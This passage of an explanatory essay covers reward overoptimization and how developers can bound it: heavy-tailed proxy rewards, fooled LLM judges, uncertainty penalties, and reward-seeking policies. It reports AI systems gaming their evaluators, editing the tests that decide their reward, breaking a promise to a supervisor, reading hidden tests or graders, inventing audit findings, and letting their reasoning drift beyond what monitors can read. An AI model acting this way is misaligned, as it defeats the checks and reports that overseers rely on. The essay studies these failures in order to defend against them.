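In the last row, the average score rises by 10 points, although the policy behaves as before 99,999 times out of 100,000 and true quality hardly changes. If scores were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise would take at least 50 nats, by the inequality from the proof above.

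Training may not find such policies, even though they exist. A training run would almost certainly never sample an answer with a probability of 10⁻¹⁸, and Kwa and colleagues say that the outcome depends on the training dynamics. They also measured mostly thin tails in two open reward models, which is reassuring.

They also ran an automated search for inputs that the larger of these models scores very highly. The best input it found scored only about 1.9 points above a chat model's average answer, and the chat model would almost certainly never produce it. A policy that gave this answer 1% of the time would have a KL divergence of 13.35 nats from the chat model and gain only about 0.02 points. The table shows the opposite case, a huge gain for almost no KL.

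Developers can rule out the heavy-tailed case by capping the score of each answer. If the cap is 10 points above the average, moving 1% of the probability to the worst error raises the average score by at most 0.1. Capping the *average* score instead makes things worse, according to Kwa and colleagues, because the policy then gains most by reaching the cap with a few extreme errors and changing almost nothing else.

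Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, replace the KL divergence with a Rényi divergence, which penalizes large increases in probability more heavily. The version of order 2 is

log Σ π(y)² / π₀(y)

In the table it goes up as the KL divergence goes down. Zhang and colleagues prove that a fixed Rényi budget limits the average proxy reward for a broad class of heavy tails, those that shrink like exp(−t^θ). (The power law in the table has a thicker tail, but its variance is finite, which is enough for order 2.)

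In one experiment, a model with 1.5 billion parameters was trained on a deliberately distorted reward. Raising each score to a power between 6 and 10 while keeping its sign made the tails heavy without changing the order of the answers. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed. Under Rényi penalties of higher order, the stronger model's score followed the proxy reward more steadily. The experiment is a stress test, since ordinary reward models usually look thin-tailed, both in this study and in other work.

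Best-of-n sampling is safer in this respect because it can't make any answer more than n times as likely, so it has a built-in cap on the likelihood ratio. But limiting how far the proxy reward can rise does not guarantee that the true reward will rise with it.

### Language models as judges

Many developers now use a language model as the evaluator. This model, called a generative reward model, reads two answers and writes a verdict, sometimes after writing out its reasoning. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, 2026) studies how policies trained with these judges perform at creative writing.

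Researchers fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter judge on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories, labeled by readers' votes, and treated its verdicts as the truth. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. It then labeled about 21,800 pairs for training smaller judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Some gave only a verdict, while others reasoned first. Each smaller judge was used to train a policy by repeatedly choosing the better of two new stories. The large judge rated the policies on the Elo scale from chess, where a 126-point lead means winning about two thirds of games.

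The reasoning judges were more accurate on held-out pairs at every size. But policies trained by the verdict-only judges reached a higher peak rating in seven of eight matched comparisons, with an average lead of 126 points across all eight. Policies trained by the reasoning judges also fell further after their peak, by an average of 130 points, compared with 60.

Longer training also raised the accuracy of a 4-billion-parameter reasoning judge, from 79.2% after 250 steps to 82.3% after 300, but the 250-step version trained the better policy. Using a larger judge helped more reliably, especially for verdict-only judges. The best judge for a 4-billion-parameter policy was the verdict-only one with 14 billion parameters.

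The large judge gives verdicts without reasoning and comes from the same model family as the others, so it may favor policies trained by judges like itself. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the stories from policies trained by verdict-only judges in 42 pairs, close to chance. One of these policies began 94% of its stories with the same line. The ranking of the two kinds of judge is therefore uncertain, but the study adds to the evidence that held-out accuracy is a poor basis for choosing a training judge.

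In the same study, loosening the constraint on the policy improved its rating over most of the tested range. Its peak rating rose from about 360 with the tightest constraint to about 1,120 with the loosest, so a budget can also be far too small. With a reasoning judge of 4 billion parameters, the largest policy peaked after about 130 steps, a medium one after about 320, and the two smallest near the end of training at about 460. A stopping point measured in training steps therefore doesn't carry over to a larger policy, although Gao and colleagues found that policies of different sizes peaked at nearly the same KL divergence.

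### Judges that are wrong from the start

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (Wang, 2026), some training runs had no useful peak. Wang trained policies with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters on grade-school math problems, in 12 combinations of policy and judge, without a KL penalty. The judge was given the problem and the solution but not the correct answer, and the reward was its estimate that the solution was right. The table shows all seven judges used with the smaller policy. The judge's AUROC was measured before training, and the other columns compare the start of training with step 150. The last column is 0 if the share of wrong answers the judge accepts has not risen since the start, and 1 if the judge accepts them all.

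| Judge (billions of parameters) | AUROC | Policy's accuracy | Answers the judge accepts | Fooled fraction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 (7) | 0.885 | 33% → 33% | 47% → 58% | 0.37 |
| Qwen2.5 (3) | 0.844 | 33% → 25% | 57% → 91% | 0.82 |
| Llama 3.1 (8) | 0.842 | 33% → 30% | 60% → 88% | 0.67 |
| OLMo 2 (7) | 0.829 | 33% → 21% | 59% → 94% | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.2 (3) | 0.762 | 33% → 11% | 60% → 91% | 0.83 |
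| OLMo 2 (1) | 0.759 | 33% → 2% | 62% → 100% | 0.99 |
| Qwen2.5 (1.5) | 0.740 | 33% → 9% | 68% → 100% | 0.98 |

Average accuracy on held-out problems never rose by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 combinations. When the larger policy was trained on the correct answers instead, its accuracy rose by 5.4 points, so the judges were responsible for its missing gain. The smaller policy did not clearly improve with correct answers either, but its accuracy did not fall much.

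Accuracy on the training problems would have misled the developers. It rose in 11 of the 12 combinations, in one case from 23% to 47%, but Wang checked four of these and found that the policies had mostly become more consistent. Their random samples came to match the answer to which they already assigned the highest probability, and that answer was right about as often as before.

Better judges tended to be harder to fool. Across the 12 combinations, the rank correlation between the judge's AUROC and the fooled fraction was −0.69, with a wide 95% interval (−0.94 to −0.14). The larger judge in each model family was fooled less, but size predicted this poorly across families, as the three judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters show.

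Another idea is that the gap in ability between judge and policy determines how quickly the policy fools the judge. Wang tested this with two judge-policy pairs chosen in advance. The 3-billion-parameter judge had the larger advantage over its policy, the smaller of the two, but it was half fooled 3.5 times sooner than the 7-billion-parameter judge paired with the larger policy. With so few pairs, Wang could not formally separate the effect of the gap from that of the judge's own accuracy.

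The same two combinations show why a budget can't be copied from one evaluator to another. The 3-billion-parameter judge reached a fooled fraction of 0.3 when the policy had moved 5 to 7 nats. The 7-billion-parameter judge reached it at 13 to 16 nats in the two runs with this measurement. A budget of 10 nats would have stopped training in time with the larger judge but too late with the smaller one.

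### Lowering the score where the evaluator is unsure

A KL budget treats all changes to the policy alike. Pessimism, a method from reinforcement learning, targets the answers on which the evaluator is likely to be wrong. It subtracts an estimate of the evaluator's uncertainty from the score:

adjusted score = score − λ · uncertainty

The same reasoning applies when searching for new designs with a fixed data set. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025) explain in *Offline Model-Based Optimization* that a search should explore uncertain regions to learn about them if it can still take measurements, and avoid them otherwise.

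A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several reward models and see how much they disagree. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, show that the usual ways of combining their scores are special cases or approximations of one formula:

adjusted score = −β · log( average of exp(−score/β) )

Here β is the weight of the KL penalty. Suppose three reward models score an answer 4, 4 and 1, for a mean of 3. With β = 10, the adjusted score is 2.9, close to the mean. With β = 1 it is 2.0, and with β = 0.1 it is 1.1, close to the lowest score. For large β, the adjusted score is roughly the mean minus the variance of the scores divided by 2β. If all three models score an answer 3, its adjusted score is 3 at every β. Developers who weaken the KL penalty should therefore also place less trust in scores the reward models disagree on.

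Disagreement among models was a poor warning sign in the protein study by Damani and colleagues, and Kim and colleagues also caution that uncertainty estimates from neural network ensembles can be unreliable. Some methods use other signals. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Discounting for Mitigating Reward Hacking* (2026) reduces the reward where the models disagree and also where human ratings vary. *Information-Theoretic Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2025) penalizes answers whose internal features are far from those of the starting model's answers.

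Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, use a single reward model and measure how unfamiliar each answer is. They train a small network to predict the reward model's internal activations on typical answers. The network predicts less accurately on unusual answers, so they use its prediction error as the measure of uncertainty. They generated up to 512 answers per question with a 3-billion-parameter model and recorded how often the selected answer was correct.

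| Test | Reward model, best n | Reward model, n = 512 | With penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K (grade-school math) | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
| MATH-500 (harder math) | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BigBench-Hard (varied reasoning) | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

With the penalty, extra samples improved accuracy on grade-school math instead of reducing it. The result depended on the penalty's strength. A separate comparison varied a weight from 0 (reward model only) to 1 (penalty only). At n = 512, accuracy was 71.2% with a weight of 0, 76.0% with 0.4 and 81.0% with 0.8.

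The last column shows that on the two other tests, the system did better when it ignored the reward model and picked the most typical answer. This works when typical answers tend to be right. It would work badly for tasks in which the best answers are rare, such as finding an unusual proof or a protein unlike any in the data, because the penalty doesn't distinguish good unusual answers from bad ones. Developers also need some correct labels to choose the penalty's strength.

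Caution early in training can do harm later. *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026) studied reasoning models trained first on fixed data and then on their own answers. Models held closer to their starting point in the first stage exploited the reward more in the second.

Subtracting points whenever a separate monitor detects misbehavior can stop the detections without removing the misbehavior, as Wong, Engels and Nanda (2026) found in *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL*.

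### Setting a budget and knowing when to stop

The following procedure combines these results.

1. **Set aside a measure of true quality that training never uses.** It needs ground truth that is independent of the evaluator, as in the earlier test procedure. Since even a well-chosen penalty can corrupt the measure it relies on, nothing in the reward should depend on this one.

2. **Cap the score of each answer,** at a level that good answers from the starting policy rarely exceed. This removes the heavy-tailed case at little cost.

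3. **Measure the best-of-n curve before training.** Developers can generate 1,000 answers to each of 200 prompts, let the reward model choose the best of the first 1, 4, 16, 64, 256 and 1,000, and label the chosen answers. That takes at most 1,200 labels. Plotting gain/d against d should give roughly a straight line, with intercept a and slope −b, and the peak is at d = a/2b. If true quality doesn't rise even at n = 4 or 16, as with Wang's weaker judges, the right budget is zero and the evaluator needs work first.

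4. **Carry over the proxy score at the peak, not the KL divergence.** KL values aren't comparable across methods, but Gao and colleagues found that the relation between proxy and gold scores was much more alike for best-of-n sampling and reinforcement learning, although reinforcement learning peaked at a somewhat higher gold score. The proxy score at the best-of-n peak is therefore a reasonable first target. The KL divergence at which training reaches it becomes the provisional budget.

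5. **Save the policy often and label its answers as training goes on.** The first checks should come well before a quarter of the planned training, since several of the runs described above peaked early. The checks should use held-out prompts and the same sampling settings each time, so that greater consistency doesn't pass for greater accuracy. With 400 paired comparisons between two saved policies, the standard error of the win rate is about 2.5 percentage points, so a single small drop proves little.

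6. **Stop when true quality has fallen at two checks in a row, or when the proxy score keeps rising while true quality stays flat.** Developers then go back to the best saved policy. Choosing the best of many noisy measurements selects on error too, so they should measure the chosen policy again on new prompts before they report its quality.

7. **Repeat the measurement after any change to the evaluator, the policy or the prompts.** If the only change is that developers retrain the same reward model on more comparisons, the old peak gives a starting point. Ten times as many comparisons justify looking up to 2.3 nats higher, and twice as many justify looking only 0.7 nats higher.

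## What perception verification can and cannot lend to AI oversight

A KL budget is based on measurements of past policies, and there is no proof that the next policy's errors will resemble theirs. For some control loops, engineers have such a proof, which combines a bound on the perception error with a bound on how far errors can push the system. The table compares the parts of that proof with their closest counterparts in a loop where an evaluator scores a policy.

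| Control loop | Closest counterpart | Where the match fails |
|---|---|---|
| True state and estimated state | True quality and score | No known equation links one answer's quality to the next |
| Distance from the training data | KL divergence from the starting policy | KL describes a whole policy, not a single answer |
| Slope of the error | Growth of the evaluator's error on less familiar answers | One word can make a right answer wrong |
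| Loop gain | Strength of optimization, 1/β | The formula holds only for ideal training |
| Safe set | Answers on which the evaluator is reliable | A random policy can leave the set at any time |
| Ground truth from a simulator or motion capture | Tests, experts and human labels | Often slow, missing or mistaken |

A known equation connects each of a vehicle's perception errors to its next position, so engineers can compute every state the vehicle could reach. A language model's answer often has no next state, and the evaluator's error instead acts by changing the policy during training. The exponential tilt describes this change for ideal training, but it gives only the probabilities of answers, not whether they are good.

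A proof that every state stays within some distance of the data rules out any state farther away. A limit on KL divergence doesn't rule out individual answers in this way, because KL divergence is an average. A policy can stay within a small limit even if one answer in a hundred comes from a region where nobody has tested the evaluator.

Staying near the data trades off against performance in both loops. A controller with a low gain may follow its route less closely. Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, proves a similar tradeoff for models trained by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), where a program checks the answers. This training puts no limit on how far a model's written reasoning can drift from ordinary language, and developers can't limit the drift without also limiting the expected reward. The drift could prevent monitors that read the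 reasoning from detecting signs of misbehavior, even if the reward doesn't depend on those monitors. In Koller's experiments, the drift appeared on tasks where training could not draw the required behavior out of the base model.

Ground truth is also less dependable when the overseer is a trained model, and training one requires precautions that a motion-capture system does not need. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a language model to investigate other models for hidden behaviors. When they rewarded each investigation by its own score, the auditor learned to make up alarming findings or report conclusions it had not established. Comparing two investigations of the same target gave a more robust reward, but Rosu and Wang also had to include harmless targets to keep false alarms rare.

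### A loop gain for training

The closest counterpart to loop gain appears in the ideal KL-penalized policy, which multiplies each answer's starting probability by exp(score/β). The following calculation is an illustration, because nobody can currently show that its main assumption holds for a language model.

Suppose the score never differs from true quality by more than δ, on any answer. Compare two policies with the same starting point, one trained on the score and the other on true quality. For any answer y, the ratio of its two probabilities is

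π(y) / π*(y) = exp(Z(y)/β) · N* / N

Here π is the policy trained on the score, π* is the one trained on true quality, Z(y) is the evaluator's error, and N and N* are the constants that make each policy's probabilities sum to one. The exponential is at most exp(δ/β). Each term in the sum N is at least exp(−δ/β) times the matching term in N*, so N*/N is also at most exp(δ/β). Therefore

π(y) / π*(y) ≤ exp(2δ/β)

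and by the same reasoning the ratio is at least exp(−2δ/β).

The worst case is an evaluator that overrates one kind of answer by δ and underrates all others by δ. These errors multiply the odds of that kind of answer by exactly exp(2δ/β). The table shows the effect at δ = 0.2 for a harmful behavior that would appear in 0.1% of answers after training on true quality.

| β | Factor exp(2δ/β) | Share of harmful answers, at worst |
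|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.5 | 0.15% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 0.22% |
| 0.2 | 7.4 | 0.73% |
| 0.1 | 55 | 5.2% |
| 0.05 | 2,981 | 75% |

Halving β squares the factor, so an evaluator that works well enough under weak optimization can be useless when optimization is only a few times as strong.

The overall objective is much less sensitive. Replacing true quality with the score changes any policy's objective (average quality minus β times the KL divergence) by at most δ, so the policy that is best by the score falls short of the true optimum by at most 2δ, for every β. With δ = 0.2, the loss is at most 0.4, even in the last row. A limit on the evaluator's error would protect this average well but would be poor protection against rare harmful behavior, which is much of what AI oversight is about.

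### What the formula leaves out

In the formula, δ is the largest error on any possible answer. Developers can only measure the largest error on answers that some policy has already given, and this measured error grows as training produces new kinds of answers. If it rises from 0.2 to 0.5, the factor at β = 0.1 rises from 55 to about 22,000.

The slope-and-gain theorem handles growing error by limiting how fast it increases with distance. Researchers have no agreed measure of distance between texts under which an evaluator's error changes gradually. Moving a camera by a centimeter usually changes its image only slightly, but adding the word "not" to a medical answer, or replacing < with <= in a program, can turn a correct output into a dangerous one.

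Developers can at least compute how surprising an answer is to the starting policy. The surprise of an answer with starting probability p is log(1/p). An earlier section showed that a single answer becomes as likely as all the others together once the evaluator overrates it by about β log(1/p), if the others all score the same. So if overrating never exceeds S points per nat of surprise, no single answer can take over as long as

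S · (1/β) < 1

This looks just like the condition S·G < 1 for a control loop, with 1/β as the gain.

Unfortunately, overrated answers come in groups. Suppose a million answers share the same flaw and each has a starting probability of one in a billion. Their combined probability is 0.1%, so they can take over once the evaluator overrates them by 6.9β. But each has a surprise of 20.7 nats, so S would have to be below β/3 to prevent this. The more ways there are to write a bad answer, the smaller S must be. I'm also not aware of any evidence that error tracks surprise closely enough for such a limit to hold, and a fluent falsehood may be both unsurprising and overrated.

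Keeping a language model's answers inside a region is also harder than keeping a physical system inside one. A verified controller keeps its system in the safe set as long as disturbances and perception errors stay within their limits. A language model samples its answers, so almost any answer has some probability. If each answer has a 1 in 10,000 chance of falling outside the region where the evaluator is reliable, the chance that at least one of 10,000 answers does is 63%. Developers can enforce a boundary with a program that rejects every answer outside it, but only if the program can recognize the boundary. A program can count the lines in a code patch, but it can't tell whether an argument is unlike anything the evaluator has judged correctly.

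### An optimizer that profits from errors

The main objection to borrowing from perception verification is that engineers developed it for drift, whereas training on a score also favors outputs that the evaluator mistakenly scores too high. Methods built for drift might therefore give false confidence when applied to this kind of training.

This objection understates what the mathematics covers. The loop gain is defined by the worst possible sequence of errors, so the theorem of Dean and colleagues applies even when an opponent picks each error to do the most damage. The factor exp(2δ/β) also allows for errors in the worst places, so both bounds hold whether or not the errors are deliberate.

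The evidence behind the bounds is the weaker part because it often consists of averages. The simulated landings were safe even though some outputs fell outside the aircraft's perception contract, but nothing in the aircraft was optimized to cause those outputs. A policy rewarded for finding them might make nearly all outputs fall outside the contract.

Capping likelihood ratios, as Conformal Policy Control does, limits how much more common errors can become, even if the policy benefits from every error. An average combined with such a cap therefore gives some worst-case protection. The objection still holds for measured averages without a cap, which are what most developers have.

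All these bounds assume that the policy can't alter the measurement. Knowing how often a judge misreads genuine test results doesn't help if the policy wrote the results. Unlike a car, which can't alter its camera images, a coding agent may be able to edit the tests that decide its reward. Two models that Redwood Research, an AI safety group, trained on coding tasks learned to do this.

### Policies that model their grader

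A policy can also learn that it has a grader, the process that scores its outputs, and reason about what the grader rewards. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) call a model reward-seeking to the extent that it represents its grader and acts on its beliefs about what the grader rewards.

Reward-seeking is different from reward hacking, which means earning high reward through actions the designers didn't intend. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (Meinke, 2026) gives the example of a model that could rig its unit tests but refrains because a grader would probably catch it. The model is reward-seeking without hacking, and testers who only look at its output will find nothing wrong. The well-known agent that steered a boat in circles to collect points in a racing game was hacking its reward, but had no concept of a grader.

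To tell a reward-seeking model from one that follows its developers' intentions, Højmark and colleagues changed what the model believed about the grader:

1. They generated thousands of documents, such as news articles and internal memos, about an invented disagreement. In one set, the grader rewards a certain behavior and another party, such as OpenAI's leadership, wants the opposite. In the other set, the two preferences are swapped.
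2. They fine-tuned one copy of the model on each set. The documents describe only what each party prefers, never how a model behaves.
3. They gave both copies the same tasks and subtracted the rate of the behavior in the second copy from the rate in the first.

A positive difference means the model sides with the grader. The documents need a second party because a model that learned only the grader's preference might treat it as the users' preference too.

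The team first tried the method on three models it had trained, one to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. The method mostly identified the right party, although the model trained to please users leaned slightly toward the grader on three of four tests.

They then applied it to versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of a reinforcement learning run without safety training. In one task, the model must promise a supervisor not to use a certain editing tool, but it can finish the job only by breaking that promise. An early version broke it 40% of the time after fine-tuning on documents saying that the grader rewards finished tasks, and 24% after fine-tuning on documents saying that the grader rewards honesty. For a late version, the figures were 87% and 9%. The late version already broke the promise close to 87% of the time before fine-tuning,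 so the change in its behavior came from the documents about honesty.

Neutral choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks, showed the same trend. Across 14 coding tests, the model sided increasingly with the grader against each of the other parties as training went on. Its choices between two of those other parties changed much less. The two Redwood Research models that had learned to edit tests also sided with the grader more than their original versions did. On short Python tasks, the average difference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points in one and from 2 to 15 in the other.

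The evidence that reward-seeking grows during training comes from one run of one model family. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to replicate the effect with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. Højmark and colleagues had warned that a null result on a new model is hard to interpret, because the documents may not have changed the model's beliefs. The o3 result shows that reinforcement learning can go together with a large increase in reward-seeking, but not how common this is.

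One hypothesis is that it depends on how varied the training is. *Physics of RL* explores this with a toy model in which each attempt at a task either involves reasoning about reward or doesn't:

expected reward = p · (reward with such reasoning) + (1 − p) · (reward without it)

If reasoning about reward helps at first, training raises its frequency p. But training also improves task-specific skills, until the reasoning no longer has an advantage. With many different tasks, reasoning about reward can still prevail if the habit carries over between tasks and the specific skills don't, because each additional task then strengthens the habit. More tasks are needed if the habit is rarer at the start.

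The toy model assumes that reasoning about reward gives an advantage on average, and it treats the habit as a single number. Its author advises against taking the details too seriously and proposes testing it on small models in which researchers can measure each quantity. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a more formal framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, and tests it across several training setups. Soubki and colleagues tracked features inside a language model as it trained on grade-school math. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction of its change, but the size and course of the change varied.

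Training may not produce reward-seeking. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes it as one of several related motivations that training could favor, and says that it is far from certain any of them will arise.

If a policy does model its grader, two of the protections described earlier weaken. Random sampling during training is unlikely to find an extremely rare overrated answer, but a policy that reasons about the grader might work one out directly. Tests also become less informative, because a reward-seeking policy may behave differently when it expects a grade, whereas a perception network makes the same error on an image whether or not engineers are recording it. According to a post on OpenAI's alignment blog, awareness of being evaluated has already influenced the results of alignment tests. Calibration data from recognizable tests may then provide little information about ordinary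 use.

### The dispute over formal guarantees

Some researchers think measurement will never be enough for the most capable systems. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) points out that critical infrastructure already has to meet high safety standards and that AI systems may soon be at least as critical. It argues that above some threshold of risk or capability, developers should have to provide evidence that justifies high confidence in a system's safety. They would write a formal model of the relevant part of the world and a formal specification of safety, then prove that the system meets the specification in that model.

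Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, replies that proofs apply to symbols and not to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars. The proof covered the program's internal logic, but it could not rule out a failed landing or even a short circuit in the computer. Dickson cites one analysis in which software accounts for only about 20% of the failure risk in Mars missions.

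Dickson also doubts that anyone can model the threats that matter most. To prove a DNA sequence harmless, developers would need to predict its effects on a human body, which has about 36 trillion cells. In 2022, a leading simulation covered 20 minutes in the life of one unusually simple cell. The harm in a chatbot's answer is also hard to model, because it depends on what the reader does with the answer, and even a true statement can mislead out of context. *Formal Verification is Overrated*, a talk published by the research organization FAR.AI, makes a similar argument about biology. The speaker welcomes formally verified software but doesn't consider it a substitute for work on AI safety.

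Defenders answer that Dickson attacks a broader proposal than the one they make. A commenter on the post points to narrower goals, such as a DNA synthesizer that provably can't make certain pathogens. That goal requires a list of forbidden sequences but no simulated human. Another advocate, commenting on *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that developers should design systems to be easy to verify. The same advocate predicted that AI would prove theorems at the level of a human PhD by 2026, and AI has since passed that level. But making proofs easier to produce doesn't resolve Dickson's main objection, which is about whether the model in the proof matches the world.

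In *Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) prove that a system cannot be safe, trusted and generally intelligent at once under strict definitions of those terms. They define a safe system as one that never makes a false claim, a trusted system as one assumed to be safe, and a generally intelligent system as one that always matches or exceeds human ability. Young, in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety*, reports a proof that even simplified versions of the problem of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently. Neither result rules out a guarantee for a narrow evaluator that may decline to judge, or for cases chosen because they are easy to check.

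The perception proofs give some support to each side. They fit Dickson's description because each proof covers a model of the loop, and engineers still have to measure how well that model matches real images. But the proofs also replace a vague question about safety with a specific assumption that engineers can test. Li and colleagues, for example, could remove the lighting conditions that broke their contract. For AI oversight, the same approach is most promising where a program can recognize the domain and someone can establish the truth afterward.

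### A draft contract for a judge of code patches

Code patches come close to meeting both conditions. Suppose an AI judge reads a bug report and a proposed patch, then accepts or rejects the patch. A contract for this judge could look as follows, though the numbers are illustrative and developers would have to set their own.

| Clause | Draft term |
|---|---|
| Domain | Python bug fixes of up to 200 changed lines, in a fixed set of repositories, with no changes to tests or build scripts. A program rejects all other patches. |
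| Permitted error | At most 2% of accepted patches are wrong. |
| Independent check | Hidden tests and human review, neither of which affects the reward. |
| Policy limit | No patch is more than five times as likely as under a fixed reference policy. |
| Lapse | The contract ends when the judge, the reference policy or the mix of bug reports changes, when the policy exceeds its limit, when an audit fails, or after 90 days. |

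With the policy limit, developers can use data from the reference policy to show that the new policy stays within the permitted error. Suppose they check 1,500 random patches from the reference policy and find none that is both wrong and accepted. With 95% confidence, such patches make up at most 0.2% of its output. The limit of five allows that share to grow at most fivefold, to 1% of the new policy's output. If the judge accepts at least half of the new policy's patches, at most 2% of the accepted ones are wrong.

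Best-of-5 sampling from the reference policy always meets this limit, but reinforcement learning usually won't. A factor of five is only 1.6 nats, and the policies in Wang's experiments moved much further than that. For such a policy, developers would have to replace the proof with an audit, for example by checking 400 accepted patches and allowing at most three wrong ones. A policy whose true error rate is just above 2% would pass this audit about 4% of the time. The audit covers only the tested policy, so developers would need to repeat it after every round of training.

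Before training, they should also sort the wrong patches by type and compare the judge's mean scores across types, as Luo and colleagues did for the robot. One type to look for is a patch that detects the visible tests and returns the expected answers. If the judge gives that type a high mean score, that would be a reason to repair the judge before using it, even if its overall error rate is acceptable.

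Developers need to protect the independent check from the policy. Højmark and colleagues found that versions of o3 looked for or read their grader in up to a third of samples on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. They also cite an evaluation by the testing organization METR in which GPT-5.6 Sol used its intermediate submissions to extract information about a hidden test suite. Developers should store the hidden tests where the policy can't reach them and return no results from them during a task. Reviewers should see the patches without the judge's verdict, and some of the patches should come from ordinary work that doesn't look like a test.

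Even then, a patch with a security flaw counts as correct if both the hidden tests and the reviewers miss the flaw. Developers worried about deliberate sabotage would need a separate contract for it, with specialists who try to plant such flaws and measure how many the reviewers catch.

When the contract lapses, people review every patch until developers have recalibrated the judge. If the policy tries to read the hidden tests or change the judge's files, the contract should end immediately, even if the measured error rate is still low, because that rate may no longer reflect how the policy behaves when nobody is checking.
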